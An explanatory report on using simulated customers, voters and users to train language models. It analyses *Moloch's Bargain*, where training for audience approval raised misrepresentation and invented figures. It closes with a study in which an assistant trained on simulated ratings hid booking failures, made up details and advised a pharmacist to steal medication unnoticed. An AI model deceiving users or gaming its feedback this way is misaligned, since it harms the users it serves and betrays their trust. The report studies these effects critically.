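# Simulated audiences for training language models: how simulated customers, voters and users are built, and how far their results carry over to people

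## What a simulated audience is and how a model learns from one

A simulated audience is a set of simulated people whose reactions stand in for human reactions when developers train or test a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. They may be customers who choose between sales pitches, voters who compare campaign statements, or users who talk to an assistant and rate it. Developers use them mainly because recruiting real people is slow and expensive, and training can require tens of thousands of reactions. Whether a model that pleases the audience will also please people depends a good deal on how the developers built the audience and what they ask of it.

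Suppose a company wants a better sales pitch for a phone case. A language model receives the facts about the case and writes two pitches. A second language model, the simulator, then plays twenty simulated customers in turn, each based on a persona, a short description of who the customer is. For each customer, the simulator writes what that customer thinks of the pitches and names the preferred one. The pitch with more votes wins. The company then adjusts the first model, called the trained model, to make it more likely to write text like the winning pitch, and moves on to the next product.

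The phone case is an invented example, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used the same procedure on 1,024 descriptions of electronics products, and also on election and social media texts. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini played all twenty personas, which came from a published set of biographies. One pass through the products therefore takes about 20,000 simulated votes.

El and Zou fine-tuned the model, which means they trained an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. If *a* is the product and *m* is the winning pitch plus the reasoning the model wrote before it, training lowers −log π(*m* | *a*), where π(*m* | *a*) is the probability the model gives to *m* when given *a*. Training does not use the losing pitch. In a variant, El and Zou also trained the model to predict the customers' written thoughts, because they reasoned that a vote alone does not show which part of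 a pitch worked.

The votes in this loop are the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, and those that earn more reward become more likely. Instead of simulating people, developers often train a reward model on records of human choices or behaviour to predict from a text alone how well it will do.

### Taking part and judging

A simulated person can take part in the interaction, judge its result, or do both. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, similarly distinguish between producing the user's side of a conversation and evaluating the system the user is talking to. The phone-case customers only judge. The simulated user in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) only takes part. It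 talks with an assistant for up to five exchanges, and then two other language models score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. Some training doesn't rely on a judge's opinion at all. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes practice tasks for customer-service systems in which a simulated customer makes requests and a program then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

A biased judge rewards the wrong behaviour, but a biased participant can harm training even when the scoring is exact, because it leads the trained model through conversations that real people would not have. Suh and colleagues describe this in reinforcement learning terms, with the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines which situation follows each of the assistant's replies. A language model playing a user tends to be more predictable than real people, who rephrase things confusingly,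 skip steps and lose patience, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of possible conversations.

Roboticists have long used "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between how a machine performs in simulation and in the real world. Zhou and colleagues apply the term to simulated users, and this report uses it for any difference between results with simulated people and results with real ones.

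### Three ways to build an audience

The simplest simulated audience is a demand equation. For example, sales of the phone case might fall by 2% for each 1% rise in price, with some random variation from day to day. The equation takes almost no computing power to run, and anyone can inspect its assumptions. It is useful for decisions about prices and stock, but it can account for a sales pitch only if somebody first turns the pitch into numbers that the equation uses.

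A role-played simulator is an ordinary assistant model with a prompt that tells it to act as a customer, voter or user. It is popular because it needs no human data and can react to any text. Its weakness is that developers have trained the underlying model to be a helpful assistant, and typical people don't behave like one. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists five problems with using language models in place of human subjects: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please, answers that look human but are produced in non-human ways, and poor generalisation to new settings. It cites a game that Gao and colleagues tried on language models in 2024. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the opponent's. People's choices varied widely,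 with a median of 17, while the models almost always chose 19 or 20. Twenty personas run on such a model may therefore give far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

The remaining approach is to fit a model to records of what people did. This can mean counting how often callers gave each reply, training a neural network on shopping records, or fine-tuning a language model on the human side of real conversations, which produces a fine-tuned simulator. A model fitted this way picks up human habits that nobody would think to write into a prompt. But the records show how people reacted to the old system, and they may react differently to the new one that training produces.

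### From dialogue rules to language models

User simulation is much older than chat assistants. It appeared in information retrieval research in the 1970s and reached dialogue systems a few decades later, according to *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024). The dialogue systems of the early 2000s booked flights or found restaurants over the telephone, and their designers had to choose a strategy for when the system should ask, confirm or repeat. Simulation was attractive because collections of recorded calls were far too small to cover the possible strategies and might not contain the best one, according to *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006). A simulated caller could supply as many practice dialogues as the learning system needed.

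The simplest statistical caller, the bigram model, chose its reply based only on the system's last move, according to how often real callers had given each response to it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues fitted this model and two more elaborate ones to 697 recorded dialogues and trained a flight-booking strategy on each. The score gave points for every detail the system obtained and confirmed, and subtracted one for each system action. The strategy trained on the bigram caller scored 129.9 with that same caller, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system in the recordings. It scored only 62.9 with a better simulated caller that had a goal and a simple memory. Strategies trained on the better callers still performed well with the bigram caller. Researchers at the time usually tested a strategy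 on the same simulator that had trained it, which would have hidden the bigram strategy's drop in score.

Two years later the same Cambridge group built a simulated caller largely from rules, described in Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues' *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The caller has a goal, such as getting the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and a stack of things still to say. If the system offers a wine bar, a correction goes on top of the stack and the caller says it next. The researchers set the probabilities by hand, without any dialogue data. A system trained on this caller then found a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 people. This shows that a crude simulator can train a working system, but the researchers give no score for a rival system in that trial, so it is unclear whether another method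 would have done better.

Online shops had far more data to fit simulators to. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built simulated shoppers for Taobao, Alibaba's retail site, from about 400 million records. One network generated shoppers and their search requests. A second learned to imitate shoppers' choices to buy, turn the page or leave, and was rewarded when a third network could not distinguish its behaviour from the real records. The researchers then trained a search-ranking system on the simulated shoppers, giving it one point for each purchase, and deployed it in the real shop, where 10.1% of result pages led to a purchase. The rates for two systems trained directly on the old records were 9.6% and 9.8%, and the new system's revenue was more than 2% higher than that of either one.

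But Shi and colleagues also found that a strong learning algorithm could do well with the virtual shoppers and badly with real ones. The simulation was most accurate for ranking rules close to the historical ones, which also offered the least room for improvement. They added a penalty for unusually large ranking adjustments, and in the real shop the system with the penalty sold more than the one without it.

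Language models took over as simulated audiences from about 2022. Studies by Argyle and colleagues and by Aher and colleagues, both published in 2023, were among the early attempts to use them in place of human subjects. Earlier simulators could handle only a fixed menu of actions, but a language model can read a campaign statement and answer in words, so simulated audiences could now be used for persuasion, opinion and open-ended conversation.

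### Five tests of validity

A claim that a simulated audience "works" can mean several things. The following tests run roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

- Resemblance: the simulated people write and behave as real people do.
- Average answers: their answers, taken together, match those of the population they represent.
- Ranking: they put messages or systems in the same order as people do.
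- Training: a model trained on them does better with people than it did before.
- Real outcomes: the improvement appears in actual purchases or votes.

Even resemblance has to be measured in more than one way. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and human shoppers on statistics such as conversation length, and on a score from a classifier built to tell the two apart. Its 4,146 human conversations include some with a deliberately bad shopping assistant, which frustrated people more and satisfied them less. A good simulator should shift in the same way when it first encounters that assistant. Simulators that drew on human data adapted more realistically than a prompted one, though all remained noticeably unlike people. A resemblance score is also easy to game when simulators are trained to maximize it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still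 Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained against a fixed naturalness classifier reached its maximum score within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

A simulator that behaves like real users can still be poor at predicting how well a system will serve them. Bernard and Balog found several cases in which the more realistic of two simulators made the less accurate predictions. A simulator can also estimate average answers closely and still rank the options wrongly. If 50% of people would buy after one pitch and 52% after another, a simulator that returns 52% and 50% is only two points off each time but picks the wrong pitch. A simulator can also rank options correctly while misjudging the difference between them. In a hypothetical example from Bernard and Balog, two systems have real scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and a simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, which greatly overstates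 the improvement.

Training with a simulated audience is harder than ranking with one, because training searches for new messages, while researchers check a ranking on messages that already exist. *LOGIGEN* trained a customer-service system with a simulated customer played by DeepSeek-V3.2, at a setting that made the customer's wording very predictable. The system performed well with that customer throughout training. When it was tested with a customer played by GPT-4.1, however, its scores on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The system had apparently learned phrasings that drew helpful replies from one model. This is simulator exploitation, which means raising the reward through quirks of the simulator that real people do not share. Training with a customer whose wording varied more produced lower rewards but a more robust system. GPT-4.1 is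 itself a simulator, so the experiment shows over-fitting to one artificial customer but does not measure the effect on people.

Even when people in a study prefer a product description, it may not lead them to buy the product. El and Zou, for example, asked participants which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, but the participants didn't have to spend money, weigh a competitor's offer or live with the product afterwards. Similarly, a voter who prefers a statement may not vote.

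A simulated audience also doesn't have to pass the tests in order. The rule-based caller of 2007 exchanged coded moves with the system and produced no wording to compare with a human's, yet the system it trained worked with people. The evidence a developer needs depends on the use, and evidence that a simulated audience resembles people is weak support for a claim about sales.

### How selection favours quirks

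A simulator whose scores are fairly accurate on average can still overrate the message it scores highest. Suppose a message's simulated score is the sum of two independent parts: its true appeal to people, and a quirk, meaning the simulator's response to features people don't care about. Both parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of eight messages scores about 1.42 × 1.41 ≈ 2.0. Appeal and quirk vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the top message's true appeal is only about 1.0.

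The general rule appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies what happens when training pushes hard on an imperfect reward model. With both means at zero, it reads:

expected appeal = score × Var(appeal) / (Var(appeal) + Var(quirk))

The table applies it to gentler and harder selection, and to quirks that vary as much as appeal or twice as much.

| Standard deviation of quirks | Messages to choose from | Winner's score | Its true appeal | Its quirk |
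|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

Selecting messages more strictly widens the gap between the simulator's results and what people would feel, and the gap widens faster when quirks vary more than appeal. In the last row, four fifths of the apparent success is an artefact. Training repeats this selection many times, each time making the winner's features, including its quirks, more common in the next round of messages.

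In every row, the winner is still better than an average message, and choosing from 100 beats choosing from eight. This result depends on the normal distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that with normal errors, the true goal can keep rising as selection gets stronger, even as its correlation with the score shrinks to zero. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The result can be worse if extreme quirks are more common than extreme appeal. For errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a negative correlation among the highest-scoring messages, so that a higher score goes with lower appeal. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, too, the true reward did not rise steadily with the imperfect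 one.

Averaging over more simulated people reduces only the quirks they don't share. If twenty customers had independent quirks, each with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their average would be only about 0.22. But when one language model plays all twenty, averaging doesn't remove any preference that the model shows under every persona.

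## Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts trained on twenty simulated people

El and Zou released *Moloch's Bargain* in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. Its main claim is that training a model to win an audience's approval also makes the model less honest. El and Zou took the name Moloch from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which describes races to the bottom, where competitors give up things they value because anyone who doesn't will lose. On this view, a seller who would rather be honest may end up with a deceptive sales model by training it on what customers choose.

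### The three contests

Each task has 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the sales task, the model receives an Amazon product listing and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it receives a candidate's biography, such as that of the Tennessee congressman David Kustoff, and writes a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it turns a news article into a post meant to get as many likes as possible. The instructions require the pitch to stay true to the product description, the speech to the biography and the post to the facts.

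El and Zou trained two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, and the main experiments took about 75 hours of processor time in total, so a small company could easily afford to do the same.

The two biographies of simulated audience members that El and Zou print as examples belong to film characters. One is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and has to get back to her aunt and uncle. The other is a bitter Shakespearean actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest* who hates being typecast. GPT-4o-mini received each biography with an instruction to immerse itself in the character, and then chose between two texts. A biography like Dorothy's contains nothing about her budget, her phone or her views on taxes, so the simulator has to fill these in, presumably with its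 own defaults.

The prompts also require the simulated customer to buy one of the two products, the voter to vote for one of the two candidates, and the social media user to like one of the two posts, so none of them can reject both options. The printed prompts tell the simulated people to read the two competing texts but don't mention the original listing, biography or article. The model therefore isn't penalized for inventing a detail unless it sounds implausible.

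### Learning from votes and from reasons

El and Zou call their basic method rejection fine-tuning. It trains the model only on the winning message, and its loss, written L_RFT below, is the −log π(*m* | *a*) of the phone-case example. The method is stable and takes little compute, but it uses little of the information in each vote. For instance, it treats an 11 to 9 vote the same as a 20 to 0 vote.

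Their second method, text feedback, adds a term for predicting the audience's written thoughts. With *a* for the listing, biography or article, *t*\_j for the thoughts of person *j*, *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two messages, and λ for the weight given to the thoughts, the loss can take this form:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ Σ log π(*t*\_j | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂), summed over the twenty people

Rejection fine-tuning gives the model one winning text for each item, or 1,024 in all. Text feedback adds up to 20,480 written opinions. Learning to predict complaints about vague pitches is meant to help the model write fewer of them, though the loss doesn't directly require this. The training prompt printed in the paper includes the product and both pitches but no biography, so the model seems to learn what this audience tends to think but not which customer thinks it.

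Text feedback also trains the model to produce GPT-4o-mini's prose, because GPT-4o-mini writes all of the thoughts. GPT-4o-mini then judges the result.

### What the models gained

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on the test items. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the comparisons.

| Win rate against the untrained model | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
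|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The abstract describes the 56.3% in the sales row as a "6.3% increase in sales", which is easy to misread. Every simulated customer buys something, so total sales cannot rise. About 56 of every 100 purchases go to the trained model and the other 44 to its untrained version. Most real visitors buy nothing, so a shop can't use this figure to work out how many more phone cases it would sell with the new pitch.

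Text feedback won slightly more often than rejection fine-tuning on average, but the advantage was small and inconsistent. In direct comparisons on social media posts, the text-feedback version won 53.6% of the time for Qwen and 49.5% for Llama. Neither method improved Qwen's sales pitches much.

### What changed in the texts

To measure harm, El and Zou used a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check every test text. They call these checks probes, and each one is a yes-or-no question:

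- The misrepresentation probe for sales borrows the wording of Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.
- The disinformation probe, for elections and social media, looks for numbers or other quantitative claims that the source text does not contain.
- The populism probe looks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".
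- The unsafe encouragement probe looks for posts that promote or glamorise dangerous or illegal acts.

The next table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| Percentage of texts flagged | Qwen untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
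| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. The abstract reports these increases as relative changes, which makes them look much larger. The largest, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. If the same model wrote two sets of 1,024 posts, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three extra pitches in 1,024. Chance would produce a gap at least that large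 more often than not.

The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different models or training methods. On social media, all the figures come from Qwen with text feedback. In sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points in votes showed a larger rise in disinformation (26.2%) and a smaller rise in populism (8.5%). The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales showed a smaller rise in misrepresentation (5.7%).

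With the pairs corrected, it is harder to conclude that models succeed by becoming more dishonest. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1% after rejection fine-tuning, the largest relative increase in the sales task, but its win rate barely changed. Llama won more likes after training while its rate of invented figures fell, from 7.8% to 5.5% with text feedback. El and Zou's plot shows success and harm rising together, but it includes only the combinations in which both rose under both training methods.

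The flagged texts are also too few to account for the gains. Text feedback raised the share of Llama's pitches flagged for misrepresentation by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, they would have accounted for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives at most 1.6 points of a 7.5-point gain. Most of the improvement must come from something the probes don't detect, possibly livelier writing or subtler exaggeration.

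The printed examples suggest how the harm might arise. In one, the untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case makes no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentions "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it describes soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the listing. In another, the source is an article reporting at least 78 deaths in a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta. The untrained model's post gives no number, the post after rejection fine-tuning correctly gives 78, and the post after text feedback gives 80. The trained models became more specific in both cases. If the simulated audience likes specific details and can't check them, training will favour details in general, and some will be wrong. This is a guess from a few examples, but it would explain how models could become less accurate without learning anything like a strategy of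 lying.

Llama may have improved partly because training pulled both models towards the same kind of post, with a similar number of figures in it. Qwen's untrained posts contained few invented figures and Llama's contained many, so this shift would have meant more errors for Qwen and fewer for Llama. After text feedback, the two models ended up close together, at 4.8% and 5.5%.

### What the probes can detect

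"Disinformation" usually means deliberate falsehood, but the disinformation probe checks only numbers. It misses an invented quotation or endorsement, and it flags a correct statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere. The misrepresentation probe checks whether a text recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an awkward way to test whether a pitch contains a false claim. The watch case might be silicone, but the listing gave the model no grounds for saying so.

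Populism is even harder to classify as a harm, since a populist statement can be accurate. El and Zou count it because they think such language oversimplifies issues, weakens trust in institutions and sets groups against each other. Kustoff's own biography includes a promise to fight regulations that are "crushing small businesses", so a speech faithful to it, as instructed, may easily sound populist. The populism probe flags about a quarter of the speeches even from the untrained models.

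Vague definitions are a wider problem in this kind of research. In a 2026 ICML position paper, Gupta and colleagues argued that many studies of deception, flattery and similar behaviour in language models need stronger evidence, partly because their concepts are ambiguous and their datasets are fragile.

El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on 100 texts, ten positive and ten negative for each of the five task-and-probe combinations. GPT-4o agreed with them on 18 of 20 texts for four of the combinations and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten harmful posts. This shows that the probes can usually distinguish clear cases, but it is less informative about the rates in the table, because harmful texts made up half of the check and only a few percent of most of the real output. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of honest pitches, that alone would produce nearly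 all of the misrepresentation found in Llama's pitches before training, and a check with ten negative examples would probably not reveal it. A constant error rate would not create a rise after training, but it would make the rise harder to interpret, especially if GPT-4o is more likely to flag vivid writing than dull writing.

### Three runs of one training

Each percentage in the table is an average over three runs, and El and Zou report the spread between them. For example, the three runs gave 1.66%, 1.56% and 1.76% for Qwen's posts before training, and 4.79%, 4.69% and 4.89% for its posts after training with text feedback. The spread mainly shows how consistently GPT-4o applies its labels, because the runs repeat the probing but not the training. The main experiments produced 24 trained models, one for each combination of two starting models, three tasks, two methods and two kinds of audience.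 Training the same model again with different random choices might have produced more invented figures or fewer.

El and Zou divide the average change by the spread between probe runs to judge how far it lies from zero. For populism with the biographical audience, the result is large, at about seven standard deviations, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs and chance differences in which 1,024 texts a model writes.

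El and Zou measured the untrained models again when they repeated the experiments with a second kind of audience, which gives a rough indication of how large that luck can be. An untrained model has not learned from either audience, and the printed writing prompts do not mention one, so its rates should be the same both times. Yet the share of untrained Llama's posts with invented figures was 7.8% in the first set and 5.9% in the second. For untrained Qwen it was 1.7% and 2.7%. Differences of one or two percentage points can thus appear without training. Many of the reported harms are no larger than that, although Qwen's 3.1-point rise in social media disinformation is.

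### A second audience

The second audience had demographic profiles instead of biographies. Each profile gave an age between 16 and 70, sex, education level, income level, and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area. El and Zou drew each attribute at random with equal probabilities, so the audience does not match the population of any country, and a few of the simulated voters could be too young to vote.

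Training worked at least as well with this audience. Text feedback raised the average win rate to 57.4% in sales, 56.0% in elections and 55.8% on social media. The largest change was in Qwen's sales pitches, which had gained almost nothing from the biographical audience but won 57.8% of contests after text feedback from this one. One possible reason is that a short demographic profile leaves even more to GPT-4o-mini's own preferences, which gives the trained model a clearer target. The difference could also be luck, since each combination was trained only once.

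The harms were less consistent. The next table gives the average relative change for each probe, over both models and both methods.

| Average relative change in flagged texts | Biographical audience | Demographic audience |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism (elections) | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation (elections) | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | +71.1% | +9.2% |
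| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Populism and misrepresentation each rose in all eight comparisons, covering both models, both methods and both audiences. Some of the increases are small enough to be noise, but such a consistent pattern is hard to dismiss, even though the comparisons are not fully independent. The election disinformation found with the first audience disappeared on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, the average of +9.2% combines a rise of 77.4% for Qwen with text feedback and falls in the other three cases.

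El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to people of every age and income, while invented figures and risky suggestions may work only on people with particular outlooks and experiences, which biographies include but demographic profiles don't. Nobody has tested this explanation. The choice of personas affected the conclusion about honesty more than the conclusion about winning. A developer who had used only the first audience would have concluded that training for votes makes a model invent statistics, while one who had used only the second would have found no such effect.

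### Twenty personas and one judge

El and Zou propose larger and more varied audiences for future work. But adding personas played by the same model would help less than one might expect from their number, because averaging their responses doesn't remove the preferences they all share from that model.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose each simulated person's judgement differs from what real people would choose by some error, that all the errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two simulated people have a correlation of *r*. The average of *k* judgements then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For independent judges it would be σ²/*k*. An audience of *k* correlated judges is therefore worth this many independent ones:

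effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With twenty personas and an assumed correlation of 0.3, this gives 20/6.7, or about 3. El and Zou do not report a correlation, and the table shows how the result changes with the value assumed.

| Assumed correlation of errors | 20 personas | 100 personas | Limit with ever more personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
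| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between personas is 0.3, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3 independent judges. Adding a second simulator from another company might help more than adding a thousand more biographies, if it makes different mistakes.

If one pitch is plainly better, real customers will agree on it and a good simulator should reproduce that, so agreement between simulated customers isn't a flaw in itself. The formula concerns the simulated customers' errors, and measuring those requires human choices on the same pairs of texts.

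Some evidence from other tasks suggests that language models agree with one another too readily. In a position paper listed under ICML's *Oral 3E Peer Review & Mechanism Design* in 2026, Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and reported a "hivemind effect" among the AI reviewers. Reviewing papers is very different from choosing a phone case, so this result shows only that the problem can be serious and doesn't give a value for *r*.

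All twenty personas could share a bias toward the simulator's own way of writing, a possibility El and Zou acknowledge. Text feedback might raise the win rate by teaching a model something useful about what customers want, or by teaching it to sound like GPT-4o-mini, which a GPT-4o-mini audience might favor.

In a further experiment, El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini itself through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, so the same model was both writer and audience. With the biographical audience, its sales pitches won 58.1% of contests after rejection fine-tuning and 56.4% after text feedback. On social media, the figures were 51.7% and 49.0%. The written thoughts gave no advantage with this audience, as one would expect if they help other models mainly by passing on knowledge or style that GPT-4o-mini already has. With the demographic audience, text feedback was slightly better than rejection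 fine-tuning in sales and slightly worse on social media. El and Zou say that these results do not settle whether this explanation is right.

This experiment leaves out the election task because OpenAI's service flagged the job as unsafe and refused to run it, though it accepted the sales and social media jobs. The refusal did not prevent the same training on Qwen and Llama, which El and Zou ran on their university's own computers.

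### The test on people

In a test reported in the paper's appendix, El and Zou recruited forty people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, at 12 dollars an hour. The test used a pair of descriptions for each of 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained for sales with text feedback. Half of the participants saw 25 of the pairs and the other half saw 24, with the order within each pair randomized. For each pair, they answered one question: "Which description would make you more likely to buy the product?" Each survey also included two questions that told participants which answer to pick, to catch anyone who wasn't reading. One person in each group failed this check. The remaining 38 people skipped a few questions and made 925 choices in total.

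The participants, who had no part in the training, preferred the trained model's text in 520 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. El and Zou describe this as strong transfer from simulation to reality, and it is good evidence that the model had learned more than how to exploit GPT-4o-mini.

The two percentages agree to within half a point, but this is partly luck, because the true human figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 53% and 59% even if all 925 choices were independent. They are unlikely to be independent, since about nineteen people judged each pair, and most of them would have noticed if the trained pitch for a product was poor. The formula for the effective number of judges applies here as well. If choices about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, the 925 choices are worth about 330 independent ones, and the preference for the trained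 model is still a little more than two standard errors above 50%. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 145, and the result could be chance. El and Zou's significance test treats every choice as independent, so the probability it gives, below 0.001, is probably too low. The number of products on which the trained pitch won a majority would have been more informative than the total.

Matching averages also don't show that people and simulated customers liked the same pitches. Each group could have favoured the trained model about 56% of the time, but on different products. The test didn't include a rival method either. An untrained Llama prompted to write more vivid pitches might have done equally well with people, in which case the simulated customers would have contributed little.

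The test covered one model, one training method and one task. El and Zou didn't show the campaign speeches to voters or the posts to social media users, so there is no human evidence for the two tasks with the clearest rises in harm. A pitch for a watch case is much simpler to judge than a candidate, though the social media results could plausibly carry over too. Other researchers have trained models to persuade a simulated juror and found a larger gap between the simulation and real people.

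The appendix describes the participants' screen as showing two descriptions and a question, and does not mention the original listing. If they did not see the listing, they could no more check a claim about silicone than the simulated customers could. They would also have had few misrepresentations to catch, because GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches from this version of Llama, or one or two in a set of 49. The test therefore shows that people liked the trained model's pitches in general, but almost nothing about how they react to false ones.

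El and Zou recognise that real users might react differently. People know things about the world and can punish a seller for making something up, so a model trained on their choices might learn to be more careful. El and Zou leave training on real human feedback to future work, and argue that the difference between people and simulations will matter less if AI agents start shopping for people. For now, whether human feedback would make a model more careful depends on whether people discover the false claims. A customer who receives a plastic watch case after reading about silicone can return it and leave a bad review, but this affects the model only if the training data includes returns and reviews. Someone who reads that 80 people died in Quetta, when the article said at least 78, will probably never learn of the mistake, and their like would count as a reward just as Dorothy's did.

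## Chat assistants trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Many chat assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The clicks make an attractive training reward because they are free to the company and come from actual users. But users often click before they can tell whether the advice was any good. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small assistant on simulated ratings. It learned behavior far more extreme than the invented figures in El and Zou's sales and election texts.

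### Four settings and a rating from 1 to 10

The experiment had four settings:

- Therapy talk: a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft.
- Booking: a user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
- Action advice: a user wonders whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or skipping medication.
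- Political questions: a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an ideology.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Each therapy-talk situation includes notes the chatbot supposedly kept from earlier conversations, listing the user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character traits. In the action-advice conversations, the user's situation can also change during the conversation. A language model estimates the probability that the user will do the risky thing after reading the reply, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether they do it. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.

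Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings in three settings, and it was also the main model that Williams and colleagues trained. GPT-4o-mini supplied them in action advice. The simulator receives a description of what the user wants and predicts the user's rating of the reply. If *P*(*k*) is the probability it gives to the number *k*, the reward is:

rating = Σ *k* · *P*(*k*), summed over *k* from 1 to 10

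Each round of training used 160 conversations per environment. The ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down, and the program discarded the rest. The researchers chose this method because language models were bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally when instructed to. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method, then made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

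In one booking example, a user wants to fly from San Francisco to Bali, but the flight search fails. The researchers had the model write private notes before it replied. Before training, it planned to apologise for the error and reassure the user that it would find a solution. After training, it wrote that mentioning the error would not help, and planned to praise the beaches and offer general information. When it replied without notes, the trained model typically pretended that the search had worked and made up details.

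The therapy chatbot gave worse advice after training. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit told it that she was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more tickets, it called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

The original Llama model had been through safety training and almost never behaved like this, except in action advice. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

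### Learning whom to mislead

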